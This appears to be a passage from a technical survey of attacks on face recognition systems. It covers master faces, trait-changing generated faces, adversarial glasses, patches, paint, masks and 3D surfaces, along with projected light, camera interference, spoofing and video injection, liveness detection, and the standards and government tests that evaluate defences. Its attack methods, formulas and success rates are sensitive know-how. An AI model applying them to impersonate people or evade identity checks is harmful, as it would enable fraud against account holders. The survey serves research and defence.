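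The absolute rates are low. With five tries at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, success on LFW rose from 0.054% to 0.441% against ElasticFace and from 0.049% to 0.143% against Amazon's service. Across 10,000 accounts, that would mean 44 break-ins instead of 5 for ElasticFace and 14 instead of 5 for Amazon. In a search of 1,000 people enrolled in Amazon's service, the same five faces would match somebody about 76% of the time, compared with 39% for random faces.

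Amazon's default threshold is 80 on a confidence scale from 0 to 100, which is stricter than either setting in these tests. The researchers measured a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 at a score of 45 and 1 in 100,000 at 69. The attack may still beat random faces at 80, but the researchers did not test that threshold.

Paik and colleagues also computed faces on an open network of their own, without tailoring them to Amazon's service, and tested them on that service. With thirty tries on LFW, these untailored faces succeeded 0.468% of the time, compared with 0.294% for random faces and 0.817% for faces tailored to the service. With five tries on LFW, they did slightly worse than random faces (0.039% against 0.049%). With five tries on CASIA-WebFace, a larger collection, they did over three times as well as random faces (0.189% against 0.055%) and slightly better than tailored ones (0.158%).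 Master faces can therefore transfer to a commercial matcher, but tailoring usually helps. With thirty tries, the tailored faces succeeded about 1.8 times as often as the untailored ones on both collections.

The tailored faces mostly look like white men, but they also match women and people of other ethnic groups. Two faces can therefore be close on the sphere without looking alike to a person.

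### Faces with chosen traits

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, exploit this gap by generating a face that matches a given person but has a trait the person lacks. For example, they generate a woman's face that matches a man.

Their method depends on a conjecture about subspheres, which are slices through the centre of the sphere, like the equator on a globe. The conjecture is that some traits have a subsphere where nearly every point corresponds to a face with that trait. To find one for women, the researchers collected the templates of many women's faces and calculated the main directions in which they vary. They then blended these directions and used an inverter to turn the results into pictures, which still showed women. The method also worked for several ethnic groups, but less cleanly for young children and for people in hats.

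The researchers conclude that the conjecture is true, but the pictures are indirect evidence because they also depend on the inverter. One inverter, for example, produced mostly white men regardless of the trait.

The attacker also needs the subsphere to pass close enough to the target's template. The full sphere has d dimensions, and the subsphere uses k of them. Kim and colleagues prove that the squared cosine between a template drawn uniformly at random from the sphere and the nearest point on the subsphere averages k/d. If we rotate the sphere so that the subsphere uses the first k coordinates, this squared cosine is the sum of the squares of the template's first k coordinates. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d, so the first k add up to k/d on average.

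With k = 128 and d = 512, the average squared cosine is 0.25, so the cosine is about 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. Many networks accept angles of up to about 70 degrees, or a cosine of 0.34. The squared cosine varies little around its average, so almost every template has a point on the subsphere that would match it. This holds for any subsphere of that size, whatever the faces on it look like, so the attacker needs the conjecture only to control the trait.

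Against a commercial service, the attacker compares the target photograph with 100 faces that span the subsphere. He can submit all the comparisons in one batch because none depends on the result of another. He uses the scores to estimate the point on the subsphere nearest to the target's template, and an inverter turns that point into a face. In addition to these 100 comparisons, he must first compare the 100 faces with one another, but he can reuse those scores for every target.

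On Amazon's service at the default threshold, the attack succeeded for up to 93.9% of photographs in FairFace, a collection balanced by ethnic group. An attempt counted as a success if the new face matched the target and a classifier detected the chosen trait in the new face. Without score queries, almost no attempts on FairFace succeeded. At the law-enforcement threshold of 99, the best success rate on FairFace was 13.7%, although the rate for one trait reached 41% in a smaller test on photographs of celebrities.

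The FairFace test compared each new face with the same photograph that had supplied the scores, so it did not measure whether the face would match other pictures of that person. The researchers also submitted the images digitally, without a camera or spoof checks. They then tried the attack on three dating apps, using profile pictures generated from their own selfies. The apps compared these pictures with live video of the researchers and awarded verification badges, even when the profile showed a person of the other sex. A spoof check does not stop this attack, because the person in front of the camera is real and the false image is the one on file. The researchers describe the attack as only partly effective on one app and give no success rate for any of the three.

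Real faces vary more in some directions than in others, which also helps to explain how the later 100-query attack in *Breaking High Confidence* passed much stricter thresholds. With k = 100 and d = 512, the proposition predicts a similarity of about 0.44, but the open networks in that study need at least 0.52 for an FMR of one in a million. In a test with exact scores and a perfect inverter, 100 directions at right angles to one another gave an average similarity of 0.53, while the 100 directions in which faces vary most gave 0.64. The attacker cannot choose a trait, and many of the attack's faces look little like the target, but some scored higher than a second genuine photograph of the same person.

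### Limiting scores and disclosure

The simplest countermeasure is to return only an accept or reject decision. Login screens already do this, so the change would matter most for services that rent out matchers. Kim and colleagues warn that it might conflict with a right to explanation under the EU's AI Act and data protection law, because companies usually provide the explanation through confidence scores. But an operator could probably explain a decision without revealing a score precise enough to locate a template. *Breaking High Confidence* notes that employees and developers with access to the raw scores could still run the attack.

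A provider could instead make the scores less precise by rounding them or adding noise, but this would lower accuracy for honest customers. Paik and colleagues expect noise to distort the attacker's map of the sphere, but they did not test this. They think errors in converting Amazon's confidence scores to cosines explain why their attack gained less there than on open networks. The provider would have to return the same noisy score each time a comparison was repeated, because otherwise an attacker could average out the noise.

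An operator can also avoid disclosing which company supplies its matcher, but this may be difficult because privacy rules often require companies to reveal who processes their users' data, and suppliers name their customers in advertising. The tests with untailored faces suggest that secrecy would weaken the attack on Amazon's service without stopping it. With thirty tries, untailored faces succeeded a little over half as often as tailored ones, but more often than random faces. With five tries, their advantage over random faces disappeared on LFW but not on CASIA-WebFace.

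Limiting the number of tries reduces the risk. On Amazon's service, the success rate at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 fell from 0.817% with thirty tries to 0.143% with five. But a low limit locks out more genuine users, and a limit per account does not stop someone from trying the same five faces on thousands of accounts.

Protecting stored templates, for example by encrypting them, makes a stolen database less useful for inversion. It doesn't stop attacks that use scores, because those attacks don't read the database. *From Measurement to Mitigation* proposes removing the directions that distinguish one person from another. That may suit a general image search, but a face recognition system needs those directions to identify people.

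The remaining option is to change the network. A face on a subsphere can match only if k is at least about dτ², where τ is the threshold. With d = 512, raising τ from 0.34 to 0.5 increases the number of faces the attacker must submit from about 60 to 128. On an existing network, a higher threshold also rejects many more genuine users. Kim and colleagues instead trained a prototype to work at a higher threshold, and the share of generated faces that matched fell from at least 97% on two ordinary networks to between 2.5% and 15.5%. In *Breaking High Confidence*, a network with more evenly spread templates reduced the attack's success rate at an FMR of one in a million from 85% or more to 41%, and one designed for tighter thresholds reduced it to 0.13%. The attacker's own network stayed the same in these tests, so an attacker who trained a substitute closer to the new network might do better.

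## Glasses, patches, makeup and light

An attacker who walks up to a door camera or past a surveillance camera can change only what the camera captures, such as his face, what he wears and the light that falls on him, because he cannot edit the image file. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 papers on such attacks.

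### What printing and wearing do to a pattern

Printing and photographing an image usually destroys a pattern too faint to notice in the file. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled a face network digitally by changing the pixels on the face by an average of 1.7 brightness levels. Printing a pattern and scanning it again introduced an average error of 22.9 levels. A worn pattern loses still more, because the wearer moves, the light changes, and the camera blurs, recolours and compresses the picture.

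Attackers therefore mostly give up on faint changes and make strong ones in a small area. If x is the photograph, p the pattern, and M a map that is 1 where the pattern covers the face and 0 elsewhere, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p.

The limit ε does not apply to p, so the attacker can use any colours he can produce. People will see the result, so he has to disguise it as something ordinary, such as a pair of glasses.

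### Designing for many views

To cope with changing conditions, most attackers use expectation over transformations, a method that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced for image classifiers. Let t stand for one random combination of angle, distance, lighting and camera noise, and t(x′) for the picture the camera would take under those conditions. For dodging, the attacker looks for the pattern p that will

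minimise the average of s(t(x′)) over all t,

where s is the similarity to his own enrolled photograph. For impersonation, he maximises the average similarity to the victim's. He cannot compute the average over every possible condition, so at each step he simulates a batch of random ones, averages their gradients and adjusts the pattern.

Averaging similarity scores over simulated views can help an attacker find a pattern that works in all of them, but the result depends on how well he guesses the conditions he will meet. In an invented example, the system recognises the wearer when the similarity is above 0.34. Pattern A lowers the similarity to 0.05 when he faces the camera but leaves it at 0.65 when he turns his head. Pattern B gives 0.25 and 0.30. An attacker who considered only the frontal view would choose A, and the system would recognise him when he turned. Averaged equally over both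 views, A scores 0.35 and B scores 0.275, so he would choose B, which works in both. But if two of every three simulated views are frontal, A averages 0.25 and B averages 0.27, so he would choose A again and be recognised when he turned.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on two 3D-printed objects. A classifier labelled a patterned turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many angles, and a patterned baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100. They also found that fooling the classifier from a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object, which tends to make the pattern easier to see.

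Attackers often add two penalties to the objective. The first, total variation, discourages rough textures, because cameras blur sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. For a pattern with value pᵢ,ⱼ in row i and column j, it is the sum over all pixels of

√((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²).

A pixel in an area of uniform colour adds nothing to this sum, while a pixel in a fine checkerboard of black (0) and white (1) adds √2, or about 1.41.

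The second penalty discourages colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 printable colours. For each pixel of the pattern, they multiplied together its distances to all 30. The product is zero if the pixel matches one of those colours and large if it is far from all of them. Komkov and Petiushko (2019) left this penalty out of *AdvHat* because it made no difference in their experiments.

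### Glasses

Sharif and colleagues applied these ideas to the front of a pair of glasses, which covered about 6% of the face image. They had full knowledge of the network and optimised the frames' colours over a set of photographs of the wearer, shifting and rotating the frames slightly at each step. They then printed the pattern and stuck it to real frames.

Three of the researchers tested the glasses on two networks, one trained to recognize 10 people and the other 143. Dodging succeeded in 80% to 100% of the photographs. Impersonation succeeded in 88% to 100% for four pairs of wearer and target, but only about 16% for the other two. When the researchers accepted only high-confidence answers, success rates fell to zero for those two pairs and from 88% to 48% for one of the other four. One wearer needed larger frames to fool the smaller network, possibly because he was the only person who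 wore glasses in its training photographs.

The conditions favoured the attack. The wearers stood at a fixed distance in a windowless room, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads only slightly. To impersonate someone on the smaller network, a wearer only had to make that person's name rank first out of ten, and the match did not have to pass a similarity threshold. According to Wang and colleagues, the 2016 glasses did not work against the best networks that followed. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019), the 2016 team's next paper, reports more robust and less conspicuous frames, produced by a generator trained to imitate real glasses.

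### Hats, stickers and phone screens

Komkov and Petiushko put a rectangular sticker on the front of a woollen hat to stop an ArcFace network from recognising the wearer. They had full knowledge of the network and simulated how the sticker bends and tilts on a forehead. Ten people aged 5 to 36 each wore a sticker made for them. The sticker usually lowered the similarity to the wearer's reference photograph by more than 0.5, compared with the same hat without it. The two smallest drops came from children under ten. Komkov and Petiushko give no success rate because it would depend on the threshold for a match, but nine of the ten people scored below 0.2, and the lowest ArcFace threshold the researchers cite is 0.328.

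Many of the stickers looked like raised eyebrows, and the sticker always moved down towards the eyes when the researchers let the optimiser change its position. Similarly, Kaznacheev and colleagues found that the forehead patch mentioned earlier lost almost all of its effect when they cut off its lower edge, just above the eyebrows, while trimming the top changed little.

An attacker can make the GaP patch without access to the inside of the network. The method starts with a blank rectangle, tries a batch of blurry grey blobs, keeps the one that lowers the similarity score most, and repeats. It mirrors each blob to keep the pattern symmetrical. Keeping the patch grey and symmetrical made it more effective in digital tests, where it stopped ArcFace from matching 81% of pairs, compared with 70% for a coloured version and 65% for an asymmetrical one.

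Ten people wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera, indoors and outdoors, turning their heads by up to 15 degrees. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames, and FaceNet, which was not used to design the patch, in 92% to 99%. Much of the effect on FaceNet came from replacing the forehead, since in the digital tests pasting a stranger's forehead over the wearer's own defeated FaceNet in 68% of pairs, compared with 86% for GaP. The same swap defeated ArcFace in only 6% of pairs, so the pattern itself clearly mattered there. The researchers did not repeat this comparison with people wearing patches.

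In *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026), the attacker displays a pattern on a phone held near his mouth instead of printing it. The researchers designed the patterns on three open networks and tested them on a commercial face recognition camera whose network they could not inspect. Five volunteers each tried five patterns five times per method. The camera failed to name the right person in 48% to 56% of attempts, compared with 24% to 28% for patterns from three earlier attacks shown on the same screen. The camera still detected a face, and the researchers report that a black, white or randomly patterned screen did not prevent recognition.

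This trial is closer to real use than the tests on ArcFace and FaceNet, but it covers only one camera and five faces, and the researchers did not test the maker's own defences. Smoother patterns did slightly better on the camera (56% against 48%), although the researchers had expected a screen to make the smoothness penalty unnecessary. With so few people, the difference may be chance.

### Makeup

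Makeup can make one person look like another without any optimisation. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, a 2026 paper on patterned clothing, cites studies in which high-quality makeup of this kind fooled face recognition systems. In adversarial makeup, a network determines where the colour goes. Adv-Makeup, for example, generates natural-looking eye shadow that moves the wearer's template towards the victim's. Other methods have to run a separate optimisation for each pair of attacker and victim.

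Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, looked instead for one dodging pattern that anyone could paint on. They described each pattern of stripes or chevrons by its width, angle and colours, and adjusted only those values to lower the similarity between photographs of the same person. They set a minimum width so that people could paint the stripes by hand.

They then painted the faces of 20 people and took 1,120 photographs, covering five head positions and two distances. The photographs showed faces with no paint, a random pattern or one of two optimised patterns. Ten research networks recognised the unpainted faces with an average accuracy of 99.5%. The random pattern reduced this to 94.9% and the best optimised one to 80.2%. The effect varied widely between networks. Accuracy fell to about 50% on two versions of FaceNet but stayed above 90% on five of the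 ten networks, including all three transformers, a newer type of architecture.

The same study first tested the patterns in simulation, using an image generator to paint them onto existing photographs. On those pictures, the best pattern cut average accuracy to 26%, far below the 80% later measured on real faces. The same pattern was the best of the three in both tests, so the simulation is useful for choosing a design, but not for predicting how often it will work.

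Good lighting and sharp photographs probably helped the networks in the trial. The researchers also set the thresholds using photographs of the same participants taken on the same day. Several participants said that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore an optimised pattern. The researchers did not measure how often this happened, but they suggest that a phone's stricter threshold might explain it.

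### Fabric masks

A face mask offers a larger surface than glasses and has attracted little attention since the COVID-19 pandemic. Adversarial Mask optimised one dodging pattern for many wearers. It used a 3D model of each face to wrap the pattern around the nose and cheeks, varied the pattern's position and colours at random, and trained against several networks at once. According to Kaznacheev and colleagues, the mask lowered ArcFace's average similarity by 0.554 on a collection of celebrity photographs and cut the recognition rate on surveillance cameras to 3.34%. An ordinary mask also hides the lower half of the face, so these figures do not show how much of the drop is due to the pattern.

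Other designers have used masks for impersonation. SASMask, for example, changes the style of the printed design so that the wearer matches a chosen victim. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to hide identity in face images, reports that the method worked in physical tests and on commercial services.

### 3D-printed surfaces

Many phones and access gates measure depth or infrared reflection, which exposes a flat patch. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with AT3D, a printed surface that the attacker sticks to part of his face. It has the relief and colouring of skin, so it looks much like a real face in depth and infrared images.

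The goal is impersonation. A detailed 3D face has thousands of points, and moving each one separately tends to produce a shape that fools only the network used in the design. The researchers instead used a statistical model that adds typical variations in shape (80 numbers), expression (64) and colour (80) to an average face. The attack adjusts these 224 numbers, renders the resulting surface onto a photograph of the attacker, and measures the similarity to the victim on a substitute network. Every step produces a plausible face, and such surfaces are better at fooling unknown networks.

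Among the worn attacks, AT3D has the strongest evidence because the researchers tested it on commercial systems with spoof checks running. They tried it on three recognition services, four anti-spoofing services, two phones and two access control systems. They report fooling systems of each kind, including unlocking a phone. They ran 50 physical tests, while the seven earlier attacks in their comparison had between 3 and 30. Only one of those seven had been tested against commercial spoof checks. These checks matter most for impersonation, since someone who only wants to avoid being recognized does not need the system to accept them.

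AT3D's search starts from the victim's shape and colouring, which the attacker estimates from a photograph. The finished surface may therefore carry some of the victim's real features, which would make it partly an ordinary mask as well as an adversarial example. In that case, the attack's success is weaker evidence that the network makes errors a person would not.

### Projected light

An attacker can also project a pattern onto his face instead of wearing one. ALPA (2020) uses a camera to locate the face so that the projected pattern falls in the right place, and the attacker corrects the colours for how projected light looks on skin. Wang and colleagues class ALPA as an impersonation attack. ProjAttacker (2025) adds a model of how skin reflects light and how the camera processes the picture. A projector can only add light, so bright surroundings wash out the pattern. Borsukiewicz and colleagues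 consider the equipment and controlled lighting impractical for everyday use.

People cannot see infrared light but some cameras can, so it attracts less attention than a visible pattern. *Invisible Mask* (2018) describes a small wearable device that shines infrared light on parts of the face. Its reported success rate of over 70% is the share of cases in a large dataset for which the researchers found a pattern that infrared light could produce, not the share of people who fooled a camera while wearing the device. A more recent method called Agile aims an invisible laser at the camera's sensor instead of the face, and can cause dodging, impersonation or a complete failure to recognise anyone.

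### Interference with the camera

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, altered the camera's image without changing the face or the lighting. They held a wire coil within 3 centimetres of an unmodified phone to disturb the electronics that read out the camera's sensor, which made faint coloured stripes move across the image. They chose the signal by looking at the distortion rather than optimising it against a network, so the attack needs no knowledge of the matcher.

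They displayed the faces of 50 people on a laptop screen, filmed them with and without interference, and tested six open networks and one commercial product, VeriLook. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, the results differed greatly:

| Network | Genuine comparisons rejected without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| Two large networks trained with the ArcFace loss | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-Face, SFace and GhostFaceNet | 5–6% | 8% |
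| VeriLook | 0% | 22% |
| DINOv3 | 0.7% | 100% |

The 100% figure comes from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network that Meta did not design for recognising faces, so it is a poor guide to deployed systems. The changes of two or three points for the three older or smaller networks are much smaller than the variation between samples, and for GhostFaceNet the change reversed at a more lenient threshold. The VeriLook result deserves more attention, because the system failed on 11 of the 50 people, in every frame for each.

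Fitzsimmons and Czajka recommend the ArcFace loss as the best defence, but GhostFaceNet also uses it and did not resist completely. The two networks that did were much larger, so their size may matter as much as their loss function. The test compared frames from the same clip with each other, whereas a deployed system would compare a disturbed frame with a clean enrolled photograph. It involved no live people and no spoof check. The attacker would also need to get very close to the camera, which is easier with a phone or a door panel than with a surveillance camera on a pole.

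### Dodging as protection from surveillance

Some researchers present dodging as a way to protect privacy. Sharif and colleagues point out that someone who wears patterned glasses to avoid face recognition in shops could plausibly blame chance for the system's failure to recognize them. Borsukiewicz and colleagues designed their face paint for people at protests and parades, with funding from the Luxembourg Army. They concede that covering the face is simpler and gives stronger anonymity, and aim only to make mass surveillance more expensive. Wei and colleagues note that researchers seldom measure how much attention such disguises attract, though this may determine whether people can wear them in public.

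The trials give limited support for this use. ArcFace still identified GaP's wearers correctly in about a third of frames. A surveillance camera records many frames of each passer-by, and an operator who combines or searches several of them may need only a few good ones. A strict threshold would help the wearer, because a smaller drop in similarity would then prevent a match. But if a police search returns a fixed number of candidates, a strict threshold doesn't help, because the wearer escapes only if enough strangers score higher than he does.

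Wei and colleagues also require that a good privacy method stop a face from matching anyone, not just its owner. The GaP trial did not test for this, because it counted a frame as a success when the system ranked someone else's face above the wearer's.

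## Spoofs, injected video and the tests that deployed systems face

An impostor can hold up a good picture of his victim to the camera, or feed a video of the victim into the system in place of the camera's images. He doesn't need optimised glasses or makeup, because the matcher is working correctly when it matches the victim's face to the victim's record. He only has to get past a separate check, usually called liveness detection, which is meant to establish that a live person is in front of the camera.

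### Showing a copy and injecting one

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), NIST's test of spoof detection, uses the definition of a presentation attack in the international standard ISO/IEC 30107. The definition covers anything that someone presents to a real sensor to interfere with the system's policy, so it includes the patterned glasses and hats of the previous section as well as photographs and masks.

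An attacker can inject false images in two ways, according to ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of an international standard. He can make an app accept a false source as a camera, or let the real camera run and swap its images on their way to the matcher. Both methods require some control over the device, which the attacker has in a remote identity check because the phone or computer is his own.

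The attacker can inject a genuine recording of the victim, a generated face that belongs to nobody, or a deepfake. In a face swap, one kind of deepfake, a network puts the victim's face over the attacker's in every frame and keeps the attacker's pose and expression. In reenactment, another kind, a network animates a still photograph of the victim to follow someone else's movements. Some software does this live, so when the system asks the attacker to turn his head, the victim's face turns on the screen. The same attack works on speaker recognition with a cloned voice.

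Liveness checks can miss injected footage because most look for signs of a copy, such as the edge of a tablet or the texture of paper. A recording of the victim fed straight into the data stream has none of these signs, and it shows a person who was alive in front of a camera. Carta (2025) explains in *Injection attack* that the method is appealing because the best liveness systems now easily detect a screen, while injection avoids the screen and loses little or no image quality.

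It is hard to establish how often criminals use injection attacks. Carta, who edits the European standard on injection and runs a laboratory that tests for it, cites a 783% increase in 2024 reported by iProov, which sells protection against these attacks. Biometric Update's *IAD procurement, testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel* reports an analyst's forecast of more than 300 million attacks in 2028. The analyst's firm co-produces a buyer's guide to products that protect against them. A percentage increase means little without the starting number, and both iProov and the analyst's firm benefit when buyers are worried about attacks. Staff at iBeta, a testing laboratory, describe a $25 million deepfake fraud in Hong Kong as the turning point, but that deepfake deceived an employee on a video call, not a biometric system.

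### How software tells a live face from a copy

Presentation attack detection uses several kinds of evidence, the simplest of which is texture. Paper has a grain, printers leave dots, and a screen's pixel grid can interfere with the camera's grid to produce faint ripples. Masks have visible edges and reflect light more evenly than skin does.

Face recognition systems can detect flat copies of a face by measuring depth. Some phones do this with infrared light, but an ordinary camera can also estimate depth from motion. When a real head turns, the nose moves further across the picture than the ears, whereas a photograph shifts or tilts as a single sheet. Checking for small involuntary movements such as blinking helps to rule out a still picture, but not a replayed video.

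Another test uses reflected light. The phone's screen can flash a sequence of colours, and the software checks whether the face reflects them in the right order and whether the nose, cheeks and background brighten by different amounts. Near-infrared light helps too, because skin reflects it differently from paper or a screen.

Active systems give the user an unpredictable challenge, such as turning left or reading out a number, while passive systems only analyse the images. Passive checks are faster and easier for the user, and an operator can run them on a server even without control of the camera, but they rely on less evidence.

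### Two error rates, and why they rise on new material

Testers report the errors of a liveness check separately from those of the matcher. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the check accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users it rejects as attacks. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the testing part of the standard, defines both rates and specifies how laboratories should report them, but it sets no pass mark. As with a matcher, moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other.

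A hypothetical example shows why operators care so much about the rate of false rejections (BPCER). Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions are attacks, and the check misses 1.7% of attacks (its APCER) and rejects 0.5% of genuine users (its BPCER). It stops 98 attacks and lets about two through, but it also rejects about 500 genuine users, so only about one alarm in six is a real attack. An operator who has to deal with 500 rejected customers may well loosen the threshold.

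Detectors do well on attacks and cameras like those in their training data, and much worse on others. A collection of spoofs contains a limited number of printers, screens, rooms and cameras. If the spoofs happen to be slightly blurrier than the genuine images, for example, the network may learn to detect blur instead of spoofs. Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *DINOFAS*. They reason that genuine faces resemble one another across collections, whereas spoofs vary without limit, so their detector learns a single reference point for live faces and treats distance from it as a sign of an attack.

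They trained the detector on three public collections and tested it on a fourth, repeating this until each had served as the test. The half total error rate, which is the average of the two error rates, was 9.09%. It rose to 21.41% when they trained only on synthetic spoofs and tested on the four real collections; guessing would give 50%. If the two kinds of error were equal, the detector would accept about one attack in five and reject about one genuine user in five. That was still the lowest average error among the methods they compared. An older network trained on the same synthetic images had an error rate of 8.9% on one collection and 39.22% on another, so a good result on one collection is a poor guide to performance on others.

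These collections are a harsh test in one respect, because commercial developers can train on far more data. But a deployed system also faces cameras and attacks that its developer never saw. *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition* (2025), a survey of attacks on phones, also lists laboratory conditions and limited variety of data as weaknesses of current testing.

### What government tests have found

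NIST's evaluation ran 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of genuine users. The developers did not know which attacks NIST would use, although all the attacks appear in public documents. NIST tested impersonation and dodging separately. The table shows the share of attacks that the best algorithm for each type missed when its threshold was set to reject 1% of genuine images.

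| Attack | Missed when checking for impersonation | Missed when checking for dodging |
|---|---|---|
| Photo or tablet, edges and hands visible | 0% | 0.9% |
| Photo or tablet, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |

NIST named an attack type only if several developers could detect it, so the undisclosed types include the hard ones. Even with the best algorithm, an operator who wanted to miss no more than 1% of type 4 impersonation attempts would have to reject 20% of genuine users. The zero miss rate for silicone masks is based on only 207 images. Even if these were independent, an algorithm with a true miss rate of 1.4% would miss none of them about one time in twenty.

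Zooming in to hide the picture's frame and the holder's hands raised every algorithm's error rates, in some cases by a lot. This suggests that the algorithms relied partly on these surroundings rather than the face, and injected video has none of them. Ngan and colleagues found two simple ways to improve detection. Many algorithms did better on video than on a single still, and adding the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack.

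The US Department of Homeland Security tests whole systems with live volunteers, which is not possible with the archived images NIST uses. In its early results, one system had an error rate of 88% on screens and printouts, while the median was 2%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The phone model also greatly affected both kinds of error.

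The department's next series, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, included a liveness test with high-resolution photographs, displays, masks and other techniques, according to Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives the results, published in March 2026. Three of six active systems and one of twelve passive ones met the department's limit for accepted attacks. The passive systems did better with genuine users. Eight of the twelve met the limit for errors on genuine users, compared with two of the six active systems.

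The successful passive system, made by Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks, rejected under 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the limit of 5%. Another, made by Idemia Public Security, accepted 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of genuine users. It met every limit but took 23 seconds per person. Paravision's product chief concluded that passive checks are no longer the weaker option. The results support that for his product, but the other eleven passive systems let through too many attacks.

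In September 2026 the department extended the tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). The programme now comes closer to testing the attacks that a remote check has to withstand, which the earlier liveness results do not measure.

### Detecting injected video

A defender can try to detect the injection or the false video. ISO/IEC's draft recommends doing both, so that an attacker needs a working route into the data stream as well as convincing footage.

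To detect video injection, an app can check whether someone has removed the phone's built-in restrictions, whether it is running on a simulated phone, and whether the camera is software. It may recognize a virtual camera by its name, by a resolution that the real camera doesn't offer, or by frames that arrive too regularly. The app can also compare the video with data from the phone's motion sensor. If the picture shakes while the sensor detects no movement, the video probably comes from another source.

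With signed capture, the device instead attaches a cryptographic signature to the images, which the server uses to check that nobody has altered them since. This stops an attacker who intercepts the images on the network, but not one who controls the phone and replaces the images before the device signs them. Signing inside the camera hardware would make that replacement harder, but most remote checks have to accept whatever phone or webcam the customer owns. The draft acknowledges that an app cannot be certain that its data comes from a trusted camera.

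Checks on the video look for flaws such as blur around the mouth or eyes, and some recent detectors also give written reasons for rejecting a face. Random challenges help against footage the attacker prepared in advance. If the system asks for a left turn and a right turn in random order, a prepared video has the correct order half the time. Five different actions in random order give 120 possibilities, so an attacker with five attempts has about a 4% chance. The server has to choose the order and keep it secret until the last moment, because otherwise the attacker could read or change it on their own device.

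Someone using a live deepfake can follow any instruction, so a challenge needs to make the face-swapping software fail visibly. The draft suggests unusual head angles or an object passing in front of the face. It is uncertain how long such challenges will work, since developers can train deepfake software on these cases.

### Testing for injection, and the European deadline

The first standard for such tests is European: CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), a provisional specification with an initial life of three years. The ISO/IEC draft, 25456, builds on it and should be published as a standard in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a post sponsored by iBeta.

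These tests look for vulnerabilities rather than measuring how often attacks succeed. Under the draft, a laboratory has found a vulnerability if it gets one attack past the system and can repeat it. It then scores the attack's difficulty by adding points for time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and access, once for developing the attack and once for repeating it. A score of 10 to 19 counts as basic, 20 to 29 as enhanced basic, 30 to 39 as substantial and 40 or more as high. An attack rated above the level being tested does not count against the system.

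At the substantial level, the laboratory spends 25 working days and tries at least ten kinds of false sample and two injection methods. The high level requires at least 30 days, fifteen kinds of sample and three methods. iBeta's examples of substantial attacks include a virtual webcam, while its high-level attacks alter the phone's operating system. The laboratory also tests genuine users, because a system that rejected everyone would stop every attack. Under the draft, for example, it could withhold a positive result if the system rejected more than 15% of them. A certificate therefore means that skilled people failed to find an easy attack within a few weeks, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many attacks would succeed. Carta himself warns that no system is invulnerable.

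Such tests will soon be compulsory for some companies. Qualified trust service providers are firms that EU countries authorise to provide electronic signatures and similar services with full legal force. Many of them identify new customers remotely. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports that they have until the end of 2026 to complete biometric testing under rules from ETSI, a European standards body. The rules cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and the performance of the matcher. In June 2025, Biometric Update's *Unissey levels up biometric injection attack detection certification* reported that ETSI was expected to require certification at the high level for both kinds of attack, using the European specification until the international one is ready.

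### Perturbations aimed at the liveness check

A passive liveness detector is itself a neural network, so an attacker can optimise an image against it too. Let d(x′) be its spoof score, which must stay below a limit δ. The method of Carlini and Wagner described earlier then needs only one more penalty:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c₁ · max(0, τ − s(x′)) + c₂ · max(0, d(x′) − δ),

where s(x′) is the similarity to the victim and τ the matcher's threshold. If the attacker starts from a deepfake of the victim, the matcher's penalty is already zero and he has to lower only the spoof score. If he starts from live video of himself, the liveness penalty is zero and he has to raise only the similarity.

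In the earlier toy example, with 37,632 pixel values and equal weights, changing each value by 0.0064 raised the similarity from 0.10 to the threshold of 0.34. Suppose the spoof score is also a weighted sum, with weights of the same size but signs unrelated to the matcher's. About half the changes then raise the spoof score and half lower it, so it barely moves. To shift both scores by 0.24, the attacker can use only the half of the values that help with both, and must change each by 0.0128, or about three brightness levels. In this example, a second network therefore doubles the change needed per value but doesn't prevent the attack. In practice, the added pattern may itself look like a sign of tampering, which the example doesn't account for.

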